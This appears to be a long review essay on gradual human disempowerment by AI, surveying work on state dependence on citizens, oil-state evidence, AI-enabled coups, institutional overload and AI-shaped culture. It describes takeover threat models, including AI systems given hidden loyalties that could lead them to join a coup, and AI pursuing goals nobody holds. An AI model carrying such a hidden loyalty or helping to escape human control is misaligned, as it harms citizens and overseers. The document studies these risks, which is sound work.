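
According to the dependence argument, governments serve people largely because they need them, and may stop if AI can meet the same needs. For example, when the last doctors who can work without AI retire, patients can no longer fall back on them. The profession also loses its bargaining power, because a government that can run hospitals without doctors needn't worry about a doctors' strike.

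Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop the argument in detail. It has four steps.

1. States need their people to pay taxes, fight, staff the administration and obey most laws without being forced.
2. This need gives people leverage, which has helped them win schools, courts and votes.
3. AI could supply the revenue, the force and the administration instead.
4. People would then have less leverage, and states less reason to serve them.

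A government that no longer needed its citizens would have less incentive to serve them, though it might still do so out of conviction or habit. But Kulveit and colleagues suspect that states have stayed responsive more because they need people than because of elections. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces.

Much of the historical support comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that war drove the growth of European states. A king who wanted an army needed money and men from subjects who could hide their wealth or rebel. Taking everything by force was expensive, so rulers often bargained and gave up some power in return. Drago and Laine describe a similar effect of weapons in the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of charioteers dominated the battlefield. Iron could equip whole armies of foot soldiers, and power spread more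 widely.

Tilly's history also shows a weakness in the second step. Russia's rulers fought their wars with what they extracted from serfs, who had almost no rights even though they were indispensable. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what the ruler needs, for example by striking, emigrating or refusing to fight. AI could therefore weaken people by replacing their contribution or by making surveillance so cheap that they could no longer withhold it.

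### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares advanced AI to oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. The intelligence curse is the prediction that governments and companies will lose their incentive to invest in people once they have AI that can replace workers. For instance, governments fund schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Without that return, schools might close even if parents still preferred human teachers.

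Drago and Laine credit the moral ideas of the Enlightenment and the growth of wealth, as well as incentives, for states coming to treat people better. They expect AI to increase wealth further. A government with only mild goodwill could then afford to keep everyone comfortable, but they argue that a country that paid its people a basic income could fall behind its rivals.

How far a state that supports citizens it does not need would fall behind a rival that does not depends on the cost of that support. Suppose two equal countries would each grow by 20% a year if they reinvested all their output, but one gives 7% of its output to its people and reinvests the rest. It grows by 18.6% a year, so it is 11% smaller than its rival after ten years and 44% smaller after fifty. A gap of 11% is probably tolerable, but a gap of 44% could decide a war. No real country reinvests everything, and rivals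 might agree to limit their arms, so competition makes it harder for a state to be generous but not impossible.

### What oil has done to governments

Rentier states, which live mainly on resource income or other rents, are the closest available test of whether states serve citizens they don't need. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, in the Middle East and elsewhere, after controlling for factors such as income and Islam. Exporters of other minerals showed a similar pattern, but exporters of farm products didn't. This fits the argument that states serve citizens because they depend on them. Farming employs many people, and its earnings usually go to them first, while mining needs few workers and the state can easily take the proceeds.

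Ross tested several explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, which reduces the demand for accountability. It can also spend more on internal security. Oil-based growth may also not bring the social changes, such as wider education, that often precede democracy. Only the first explanation is about taxation, and Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury's doubts about it. Waterbury says harsh taxes in the Middle East have caused revolts but haven't led people to demand democracy.

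Oil and dictatorship could also be correlated because bad governments fail to build other industries and so end up relying on oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by using data going back to 1800 and statistical models with country fixed effects. These remove lasting differences between countries and in effect compare each country with its own past. They found no evidence that resource wealth held back democracy, and judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources had benefited politically or been unaffected.

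Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. No country produced any oil between 1800 and 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced at least $100 worth per person a year, in 2007 dollars. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross raised the threshold for significant oil to $500 per person. The effect remained when they used Haber and Menaldo's fixed-effects model and allowed for a break around 1980.

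They also object that Haber and Menaldo's count of 53 countries has no control group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic, but states without oil democratized much faster. Looking only at the oil states therefore can't show whether oil held democracy back.

Andersen and Ross attribute the break to the nationalisations of the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over most of the oil profits that a few foreign companies had previously kept. This makes the comparison with AI more exact, because oil seems to have helped dictators only once the money reached them. A government that could collect little tax from AI companies would not be a rentier state, though the companies might have power over it.

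The reanalysis is convincing on its main point, but it concerns dictatorships that fail to become democracies. Citizens of rich democracies face a different risk, that a large new income could turn a democracy into a dictatorship, and the evidence on that is more reassuring. Haber and Menaldo's 2009 working paper found no link between growing reliance on resources and the undermining of democracy. Thad Dunning's research, as summarised in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, found that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil.

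Dictatorships with similar resource incomes have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most of its people stayed extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear revolt. If that explains why Omanis did well, a ruler with an automated army would have less reason to provide for citizens.

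### Institutions that came before the money

Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, yet it remains one of the world's most successful democracies. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that Norwegians already had a stable democracy, an honest bureaucracy and critical media when they found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already quite democratic did not.

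Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse will be visible when a typical rich country's revenue resembles that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of Congo. This would be a poor warning sign, because Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to the share Norway gets from oil. The quality of the institutions that receive the money appears to matter more than the share of revenue it makes up.

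Still, Norway is only a partial test. Most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still run the ministries, serve in the army and work on the oil platforms. Even Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75% of its revenue from oil, needs people to run its government and guard its rulers. Good institutions can survive when a state has a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work. But no state has ever been able to do without that work entirely, so history can't show whether good institutions would survive in one that could.

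### Pensioners and the power of the vote

Pensioners seem to be a counterexample to the dependence argument. Most no longer work, they are too old for military service, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax. Yet politicians in democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions. Drago and Laine's account would explain this, because they say that powerful organisations care about people who offer a return on investment or who can affect their hold on power, including by voting. Pensioners offer little return but cast many votes. If votes are enough, the citizens of an automated country might be like pensioners, few of whom work but whose votes parties still seek.

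The natural reply is that workers, whom the state does need, protect pensioners. They have elderly parents whom they would otherwise have to support, and they expect to grow old themselves. If a government cancelled an election to abolish pensions, it would risk strikes by nurses and engineers and disobedience in the police. Pensioners' votes therefore count partly because other people would defend the election. In a fully automated country, nobody could defend it by striking or disobeying orders.

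This reply is hard to test because no country has had pensioners without workers. States generally treat refugees and prisoners worse than pensioners, which suggests that goodwill alone is weak protection. But refugees and prisoners often lack both votes and influential relatives, so it is unclear from their treatment which of the two matters more.

Pensioners show that a person can be safe without being useful. Safety may instead depend on whether enough members of a population are needed and care about the rest. If so, protection wouldn't decline in step with employment. It might last while 95% of people were out of work, provided the other 5% had ordinary families and friends, and then fail when machines or a small loyal clique replaced those workers.

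### Soldiers who can refuse

A government that doesn't need its people's work or taxes may still fear a crowd in the capital, because soldiers might refuse to fire on it. Kulveit and colleagues write that human security forces can refuse particular orders, and can overthrow a government, or let others do so, if it harms them or the communities they come from. Automating these forces would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance could help the state stop protests before they grow.

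Suppose an illegal order can succeed only if 100 officers cooperate, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all 100 cooperate is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If automation reduces the number of officers to ten, the chance rises to about 60%, even though each remaining officer is just as likely to refuse as before. Real officers watch one another, so obedience and mutiny both spread, and a few refusals may not stop an operation. But the calculation shows why replacing most of the people in a chain of command can be nearly as dangerous as replacing all of them.

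Davidson doubts that humans would lose their property to AI, but he is much more worried about small groups seizing power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), he, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, and that advanced AI could make this unnecessary, even in established democracies.

Heads of state or company directors might replace staff who were partly loyal to the law with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone who helps develop a system might give it a secret loyalty that persists after a government or army adopts it. Or a few people might have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy and cyber attack. The most likely plotters are therefore people who already lead a government or an AI company.

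The plotters of a coup of this kind would need AI systems able to do the work of soldiers or officials. They would also need either enough authority to deploy those systems or a large lead over their opponents, who would presumably have AI too. Parliaments and generals have good reasons not to let one person command every automated weapon. These obstacles are serious while several institutions control capable systems, but much less serious if one company or office moves far ahead.

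Automation could even make coups harder. If an army's AI systems all refused clearly illegal orders, a general couldn't look for a few willing units, as he might among human soldiers. But if the systems are all copies of one model, a single flaw or hidden loyalty could lead them all to join a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to assist coups, and independent experts to check them for secret loyalties. They also propose that several parties share access to the most powerful capabilities.

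### Institutions that stop hearing people

Citizens could lose influence even if there is no coup and the state still needs them. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes government as a loop in which people send in votes, complaints and appeals, institutions process them, and people respond to the results. AI can break this loop even if every system does what its user wants.

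Public agencies rely on the effort of writing to them to keep the number of letters within what their staff can read. After the 2020 US election, activists without advanced AI sent so many public records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. With AI, one person can now produce thousands of distinct and plausible submissions at almost no cost, and agencies often have a legal duty to process them.

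Suppose an agency can read 500 submissions a day and normally receives 400, all from local residents. A campaigner then adds 9,600 written by AI. If the agency reads 500 at random, only about 20 will be from residents. A filter that catches 95% of the campaigner's submissions and wrongly rejects 5% of the residents' would leave 480 from the campaigner and 380 from residents. If the agency reads 500 of those at random, about 221 will be from residents, which is far better than 20 but only a little more than half of the 400 it normally reads.

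Filtering real submissions is harder because residents also use AI, sometimes to write appeals they couldn't easily write themselves. Agencies may therefore charge fees or demand more complicated forms, which favours people with money and lawyers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each submission comes from a real person, without revealing more about that person than necessary.

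Decisions on appeals can also become harder to challenge when an AI model makes them. A court can question an official about a decision, but nobody can reliably confirm that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer. The model's developer may also cite trade secrecy to refuse investigators access.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues respond to the objection that societies will adapt to AI, as they did to the printing press and the internet, by arguing that AI is changing much faster. Agencies can probably handle a surge in letters if they want to, since checking identities isn't a new problem. Their willingness may depend on how much the government still needs the people who write. A tax office has a strong reason to answer complaints from workers if millions of workers provide its revenue, but much less reason if nearly all of it comes from a dozen AI companies.

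### Paying people and gaining power over them

If the economy stops providing for people, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This could replace lost wages but make the political problem worse. People would need a trustworthy state to provide for them just as they were losing the leverage that helped to keep it trustworthy. Kulveit and colleagues call this burden-shifting.

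Today, a general strike costs the government money. If everyone lived on state payments, the government would lose little from a protest and could punish the protesters by delaying their payments. A minister who wanted to silence one city could announce that its residents' payments were under review.

The same difficulty arises when people ask the state to protect their culture. If AI-made propaganda became a serious danger, a government could regulate it, but the power to decide what counts as propaganda would also help it suppress criticism. Strengthening democracy instead would make the state more responsive to whatever beliefs the propaganda had spread.

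Burden-shifting is a reason to make payments difficult to withhold, not to leave people without an income, since someone who can't buy food has even less ability to resist a government. A law could require equal payments to every adult on fixed dates, give officials no discretion and put the money in an independent fund.

### Laws that do not depend on goodwill

A constitution could guarantee votes, payments and the right to protest, and require a large majority to change them. These guarantees work only if someone obeys the courts when the government does not. At present, they depend on officials and soldiers who would refuse unconstitutional orders. If AI systems replace those people, the guarantees will depend on the systems' instructions and on who can change them.

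One safeguard would be for the legislature, the courts and the military each to run their own systems, from different suppliers, so that no single official or developer could redirect them all. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public bodies compare several models on the same cases and be able to change suppliers quickly. They point out that whoever writes the rules for a model, including what it may discuss or refuse to do, also influences any government that relies on it. Using several suppliers reduces this influence, but less so if their rules are similar.

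They also propose "institutional safety levels", which would add safeguards as AI took on more consequential work. A court that went from using AI only for internal research to using it to recommend sentences would automatically have to tell defendants, keep full records, require human approval and provide a right of appeal. Because this would be decided beforehand, nobody would have to argue for these safeguards again each time the court wanted to save money.

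Moon and Boudreaux suggest keeping a minimum human presence in high-stakes decisions. This would be most valuable in posts that authorise force, count votes or release public money. It would cost little compared with keeping people in every job, but the armed forces would face strong pressure to drop slow human checks, even though a person's refusal to follow orders may matter most there.

Training AI systems to obey the law avoids some of that problem, but a government can change the law. If the government filled the highest court with loyal judges who then approved indefinite emergency rule, a perfectly law-abiding system might enforce that rule. Human soldiers might recognise the trick and refuse. Designers could tell the systems to follow basic constitutional principles even against a court's ruling, but that would give the systems, or the people who wrote the principles, the final say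 over the constitution.

Timing matters for all these measures. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive, and Norway's experience supports building institutions before the income arrives. A legislature can also bind future governments more easily while breaking the rules still requires human officials. But acting early means writing the rules before anyone knows which jobs AI will replace.

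## Culture produced and selected by AI

Laws last partly because people believe in them, and people learn most of their beliefs from one another. Researchers who study cultural evolution treat beliefs, practices and works of art much as biologists treat inherited traits. People vary them, copy some and drop others. If a baker changes a bread recipe and the neighbours prefer the new loaf, they copy the new recipe and drop the old one.

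An idea can spread because it helps the people who hold it, as a good recipe does, but also because it exploits their weaknesses or because believers force others to join. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, argued that the harm is limited because a community whose ideas ruin it tends to lose out to others, and the ideas disappear with it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have almost none today.

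This limit is a loose one. Foot-binding crippled Chinese women for centuries without ruining the families that practised it.

### What changes when AI does the copying

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the limit has held only because every idea needed people to create it, choose it and pass it on. The printing press copied books, but people still wrote them and decided which to print. AI systems could create, choose and pass on ideas themselves. The argument has three parts, and someone could accept any one without the others.

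AI could change which ideas succeed. People pass on what they remember and enjoy, while AI systems may favour whatever they can easily process and reproduce, or whatever benefits them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts became part of the training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, from a different company, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But people still did much of the selecting in this case. Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to suppress the personality.

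AI could also speed up cultural change, which might be dangerous even if people still chose which ideas spread. Websites already test different versions of a page to see which keeps visitors longest. AI systems could test far more versions, and could do this for political creeds as well as webpages. Chatbots can already out-argue expert human persuaders. Societies have spent decades learning to recognise spam and online radicalisation, and if culture changed faster, they would have less time to learn about each new danger.

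Finally, harmful ideas might no longer need human hosts. Suppose that every 100 followers of a destructive creed recruit 10 new ones each year, while the creed ruins 30 of them. The number of followers falls by 20% a year, so only about 11% are left after ten years. Now suppose AI systems also recruit 1,000 people a year, however few followers there are. The number of followers then settles at

1,000 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5,000,

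and the creed ruins 1,500 people a year for as long as the systems keep recruiting.

AI could weaken the limit without spreading any ideas. Davidson, who rejects much of the argument, accepts this point. Cultures have had to keep people productive, because a community that stopped working would starve. If machines do the work, a community could survive beliefs that leave its members unable to do anything useful.

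### Productive but marginal

In the milder of the futures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but has little influence. AI makes most of the entertainment and teaching material, while human artists serve niche markets or direct AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work, share knowledge online and build ties between tribes, yet their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

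The comparison with Indigenous cultures shows that a culture can be productive without being influential, so a boom in human art wouldn't prove that people were still steering culture as a whole. But the comparison is poor evidence about how humanity would lose its influence. Governments took Indigenous peoples' land by force and sent their children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. Canada banned the potlatch, a ceremonial feast, from 1885 to 1951. Coercion, not listeners' preference for other songs, made Indigenous songs marginal, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that needs no force. Their claim that these cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever also needs qualifying, since many Indigenous languages have few speakers left.

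Kulveit and colleagues say such a future wouldn't be obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people who had lost influence over culture could no longer correct it if it became harmful.

### The audience and its tastes

Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that even if AI produces nearly all culture, people will remain the main audience as long as they have most of the money. He argues that an ideology calling for human extinction would attract few people, because people have strong instincts to stay alive. He accepts that some content will exploit people's weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. But he expects its victims to visibly do badly and lose status, and other people, including later generations, to copy those who are flourishing. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and he thinks very anti-human cultures could develop if people lost their wealth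 and legal protections.

Copying successful people works best when the results of their habits are quick and easy to see. Smoking, for example, looked glamorous for decades before doctors established that it was killing people. Davidson's mechanism would also be weaker if people no longer earned wages. Today, someone who watches videos all night may lose their job. If everyone lived on dividends or a basic income, that person would receive the same payment as a more sensible neighbour, and would lose economic influence only by saving less.

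A more basic objection, made in a reply to Davidson's notes, is that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever supplies most of the culture also influences the demand for it. Economists usually take consumers' preferences as given. The reply gives the example of anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have little money but influence right-wing debate in the United States. Davidson answers that humans will own the AI systems that produce culture and will therefore control this influence too. That is less reassuring if the owners are shareholders who want only a good return. Their company could fill the web with whatever attracted the most clicks, even though none of them would have chosen that culture.

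Other people have always shaped everyone's tastes, so the point about tastes doesn't settle the dispute. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this, and observe that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. They think a culture can still be judged by how well people live in it. By that standard, they need to show that AI would push tastes in a worse direction than parents, priests and advertisers have.

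Another commenter on Davidson's notes is more hopeful. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because few writers were as witty. If AI makes wit easy to produce, every side can have plenty. Even if groups that want humans to stay in control funded only 1% of all content, that content might be as entertaining as the other 99%. People could then choose whichever they found more convincing, as long as recommendation systems showed them both.

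### How much text AI writes

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of webpages. They used programs that detect AI writing and corrected the results for the programs' error rates, which they estimated partly by running the programs on pages from before 2022. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of pages contained text written or edited by AI. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

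Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive but found a much lower figure, with significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Pew relied on a single detector and didn't correct for its errors in the same way, which may explain some of the difference. Old pages also lower the overall share. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, more than a third showed signs of AI authorship. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) similarly classified about 35% of newly published English-language websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Dolezal and colleagues covered only text and call for similar studies of images, which they think could undermine trust more because people have long treated photographs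 as evidence.

These studies support the claim that AI now produces a large share of new writing, but not the claim that people mostly read AI writing. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the web's most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central, such as small business sites. They ranked sites by a score that can be read as the share of time someone clicking links at random would spend on each. The most central sites had about 4% of the pages in the study but would receive about 30% of that person's time. Real readers don't click at random, but they probably see less AI text than its overall share of pages suggests. To assess human influence on culture, Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring AI's share of widely consumed content, which differs from its share of all pages.

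### Songs that few people play

On the French streaming service Deezer, AI-generated music makes up a large share of new uploads but a small share of listening. According to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), the service was receiving almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by April. AI music's share of new uploads passed half at its peak in June, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). But in April AI tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer classed 85% of such streams in 2025 as fraudulent. If that rate still held in April, genuine listening to AI music was less than half a percent of all streams.

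This fits Davidson's view that audiences can ignore a very large supply, but Deezer attributes the low figure to its own measures. It keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and had excluded more than 42 million by October, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). In July it also said it would delete AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months. The company therefore did much of the selecting for its listeners.

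The fraudulent streams are probably the closest thing today to culture without human hosts, since bots are likely to be playing songs that machines made. But the people behind the fraud want royalties, and Deezer refuses to pay for these streams. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists according to their share of total streams. On such a service, undetected bots could take income from human musicians even if no human listened to the songs the bots played.

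People may hear more AI music on other streaming services than on Deezer. The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter* reports that, of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, about 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. In a Deezer-commissioned survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, 74% of streaming users believed they had no such tracks in their playlists. The two groups are different and one track isn't much, but the gap suggests that many listeners don't know when they are hearing AI music.

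That is a problem for Davidson's argument, because people can't reject AI music on principle if they don't recognise it. In the same survey, 43% of streaming users said they would skip a fully AI-generated track, according to Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music* (2026). But Anadolu Agency's *AI-generated music floods streaming platforms. What comes next for artists?* cites a 2025 survey in which 97% of participants failed to identify such music correctly. Labels would help, as would the setting Deezer plans to introduce in December to remove AI tracks from search results. Anadolu Agency also notes that no other major streaming service has published comparable figures, so Deezer's may not be typical.

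Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says people replay AI songs they like as they would any others, but feel much less attached to the artists. If he is right, AI could supply many songs without gaining the influence famous musicians have over fashion and politics.

### Whether ideas are becoming more alike

Dolezal and colleagues also measured how similar websites were in meaning, using a score on which 1 means identical. AI-generated and AI-assisted sites scored 0.070 on average when compared with one another, about a third higher than the 0.053 for other sites. They were also much more positive in tone, with an average positive sentiment score about twice as high. Across 33 monthly samples, websites as a whole tended to be more similar in months when more of them were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

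This bears on the claim that AI changes which ideas succeed, because people have less to choose from when the alternatives are similar. But both similarity scores are close to zero, so even the AI sites had little in common on average. The AI sites may also be more alike because AI is popular for certain kinds of page, such as advertising. Anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 could have produced the monthly pattern. The study doesn't show that people's own ideas have converged.

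Evidence on whether AI is changing writing style is mixed. In Dolezal and colleagues' survey of American adults, 83% agreed that individual writing styles were giving way to a uniform voice, but the study found no significant evidence of this on the web. With only 33 monthly samples, it could have missed a modest change. Bestvater and colleagues found that dashes had become about twice as common on recently published pages since 2023, and that the frequency of words AI models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "testament", had more than doubled. Their figures combine human and AI writing, so they can't show whether people have started to write like chatbots.

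Some of AI's habits could persist without readers choosing them. AI companies train new language models largely on webpages, so text written by earlier models influences later ones. Sydney's personality reached other companies' models in the same way. Dolezal and colleagues say it is still unclear whether models deteriorate when they learn from the output of many different models rather than their own.

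### AI companions

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take on some of the roles of friends, partners and therapists. Few people get as much patience and affection from others as they would like, and a chatbot can provide both at any hour. Kulveit and colleagues point to AI romantic partners and to people who describe chatbots as close friends, without giving figures for either. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 24% use them every day, according to Bestvater and colleagues. These figures set only a rough upper limit on the share who use chatbots for companionship, because they include people who only want a recipe or help with a spreadsheet.

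AI companions are more relevant to the dispute over tastes than AI songs are, because someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may also ask it what to watch, read and believe. Companions could also weaken the safeguard Davidson relies on, because a person who spends less time with other people has fewer chances to notice who is flourishing and copy them.

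## The argument that every human, not just most, could lose control

When a company replaces its staff with AI, its owners usually gain the bargaining power that the staff lose, and a ruler with an automated army gains power over his citizens. In both cases someone is still in control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could continue until the owners and the ruler lose control too. They published the argument in January 2025 and presented a version of it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

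### Six claims about economies, cultures and states

Kulveit and colleagues call an economy, a culture or a state aligned if it broadly produces what people want. Their argument has six claims.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human preferences fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
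3. If they came to need less human work and thought, people would lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results could drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI would pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Because the systems depend on one another, a drift in one can worsen the drift in the others.
6. If they all drifted together, humans would probably be permanently disempowered, and this would be an existential catastrophe.

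Claims 1 and 2 are about the present and the past, so historians and economists can test them, for instance by studying oil states. Claims 3, 4 and 5 are empirical predictions. Claim 6 combines a prediction with a value judgement, because someone could expect humans to lose control and still deny that it would be a catastrophe.

The argument also depends on an empirical assumption missing from the list, that AI will become more competitive than people in almost every role. The word "humans" in the last claim is also ambiguous. If all but a few hundred people lost their influence, most of humanity would be disempowered, but humans would still be running the world.

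### How a loss in one system spreads to the others

Suppose AI-run firms earn most of a country's income. They spend some of it on lobbying, and the government drops its limits on AI in the civil service, which leaves fewer officials who might object to the next request. The firms also fund media that present human oversight as slow and dangerous. Voters who believe this elect parties that promise to remove more oversight, and the firms grow faster. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that each decision could be reasonable while the combined effect weakens the institutions people use to challenge decisions.

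In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson responds separately to the arguments about the economy, culture and the state. One of Kulveit's co-authors objects in the comments that this misses the point. Their main fear is that people will come to believe in handing over as much power to AI as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson replies by asking why the three systems, which start out fairly good, wouldn't help keep one another good. For example, people with money can pay for culture they like and support politicians who protect their property.

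Both effects are possible, and the outcome depends on their strength. Suppose we score human influence over each system out of 100, and automation directly removes d points from the economy. If every point lost anywhere causes a further loss of b points elsewhere, then

total loss = d + bd + b²d + … = d/(1 − b).

If people first lose 10 points of influence and each point lost causes a further loss of 0.5 points, the total loss is 20 points. If each point lost causes a further loss of 0.8 points, the total is 50. If it causes a further loss of one point or more, the losses continue until people have no influence left. If people resist and win back 0.3 points for every point they lose, the loss of 50 shrinks to 20. Mutual reinforcement can therefore end in a modest loss or a total one, and nobody has measured how strong it is.

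### Earlier versions of the argument

The first half of *What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a society that keeps getting better at whatever it can measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than actual crimes, and a company can measure what customers say about their lives more easily than how their lives are going. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of ways to improve the measurement. People notice the early failures and correct them, but the corrections also rely on measurements, and eventually people can no longer control where their society is going. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", in contrast to the sudden takeover in the post's second half.

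An EA Forum post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, presents Kulveit and colleagues' paper as further support for Christiano's prediction. But Christiano describes AI systems that pursue goals nobody really holds, while Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even to systems that do what their developers want.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, described a "production web" in 2021. In his story, companies adopt software that advises managers and then let it manage. The most automated companies make deals and build things faster than the rest. They come to trade mainly with one another in materials, construction and electricity, until they need nothing from companies outside the web. They also sell people goods at very low prices, so it is hard to prove in court that they do harm, and even their directors can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or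 appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, they depend on them too heavily to stop them. Production eventually destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

Critch's main point is that this outcome hardly depends on what any one company does. If one board refused to automate, a rival would take over its business.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) distinguishes "decisive" existential risks, in which disaster comes abruptly, from "accumulative" ones, in which lesser harms build up. According to Jedlička's summary, her main scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and rights violations. Together, these harms wear down a society's resilience until a chain of events causes an irreversible collapse.

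Kasirzadeh can easily explain why everyone would lose control, because after a collapse even owners and rulers would have little left to own or rule. Critch and Kulveit and colleagues each describe factories and ministries that keep working extremely well for a long time, so they have to explain why no human is in charge of these institutions.

### Power for a few people or for nobody

Davidson thinks the arguments for gradual disempowerment fail to explain how every human, not just most, could lose control. In his view, the convincing versions either involve misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of humans. He accepts that markets and political competition could disempower most people without anyone plotting to seize power. But only dozens of people lead the main governments and AI companies, and if AI is aligned with them, they can have truthful superhuman assistants to warn them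 when they are about to lose control. Davidson guesses, without giving a calculation, that a future in which everybody loses control despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Several commenters on Kulveit and colleagues' paper similarly objected that shareholders, directors and ministers care a great deal about keeping their power. Before agreeing to a new arrangement, each could ask an AI system whether they would lose that power as a result, and refuse if the answer was yes. On this view, ordinary selfishness is enough to keep some humans in control, even if they never cooperate with one another.

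### How the last powerful people could lose control

Suppose thirty people, including two heads of government and the chief executives of several AI companies, make all the important decisions on Earth. Humanity as a whole loses control only if these thirty lose it too.

Competition might force the leaders to hand control to AI. Suppose two leaders each decide every year whether to keep human checks on their AI systems. If both keep them, each gains 3. If both drop them, each gains 1. If only one drops them, that leader gains 5 and the other gains nothing. In any single year, each leader does better by dropping the checks, whatever the other does. But if each threatens to drop the checks for good if the other does, keeping them is better for any leader who values next year at least half as much as this year. Economists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Davidson expects the leaders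 to cooperate because there are so few of them and AI can help them negotiate.

The threat works only if each leader can detect a breach and will still be able to punish it. A leader who could win outright by secretly dropping the checks for a year would have no punishment to fear. Detection could also be difficult. Davidson constructs a scenario against his own position in which one country's AI can't trust another's without inspecting its code and training data, and the other country refuses because the inspector might pass on its secrets. Kulveit's co-author adds that even when everyone would gain from cooperating, there may be no obviously right way to divide the gains, so the talks can fail.

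Leaders might also give up control knowingly. The co-author imagines one who agrees to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let his AI do as it likes with his domain. Leaders who accepted such deals would gain an advantage over those who refused, which would pressure the others to accept too. Davidson considers a trade in which a group raises its relative status by 5% over 20 years in exchange for a 1% higher chance of doom. If leaders made 50 such trades, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, the total chance would be about 40%. Davidson expects most people to refuse, because those who can look forward to very long and pleasant lives have a lot to lose.

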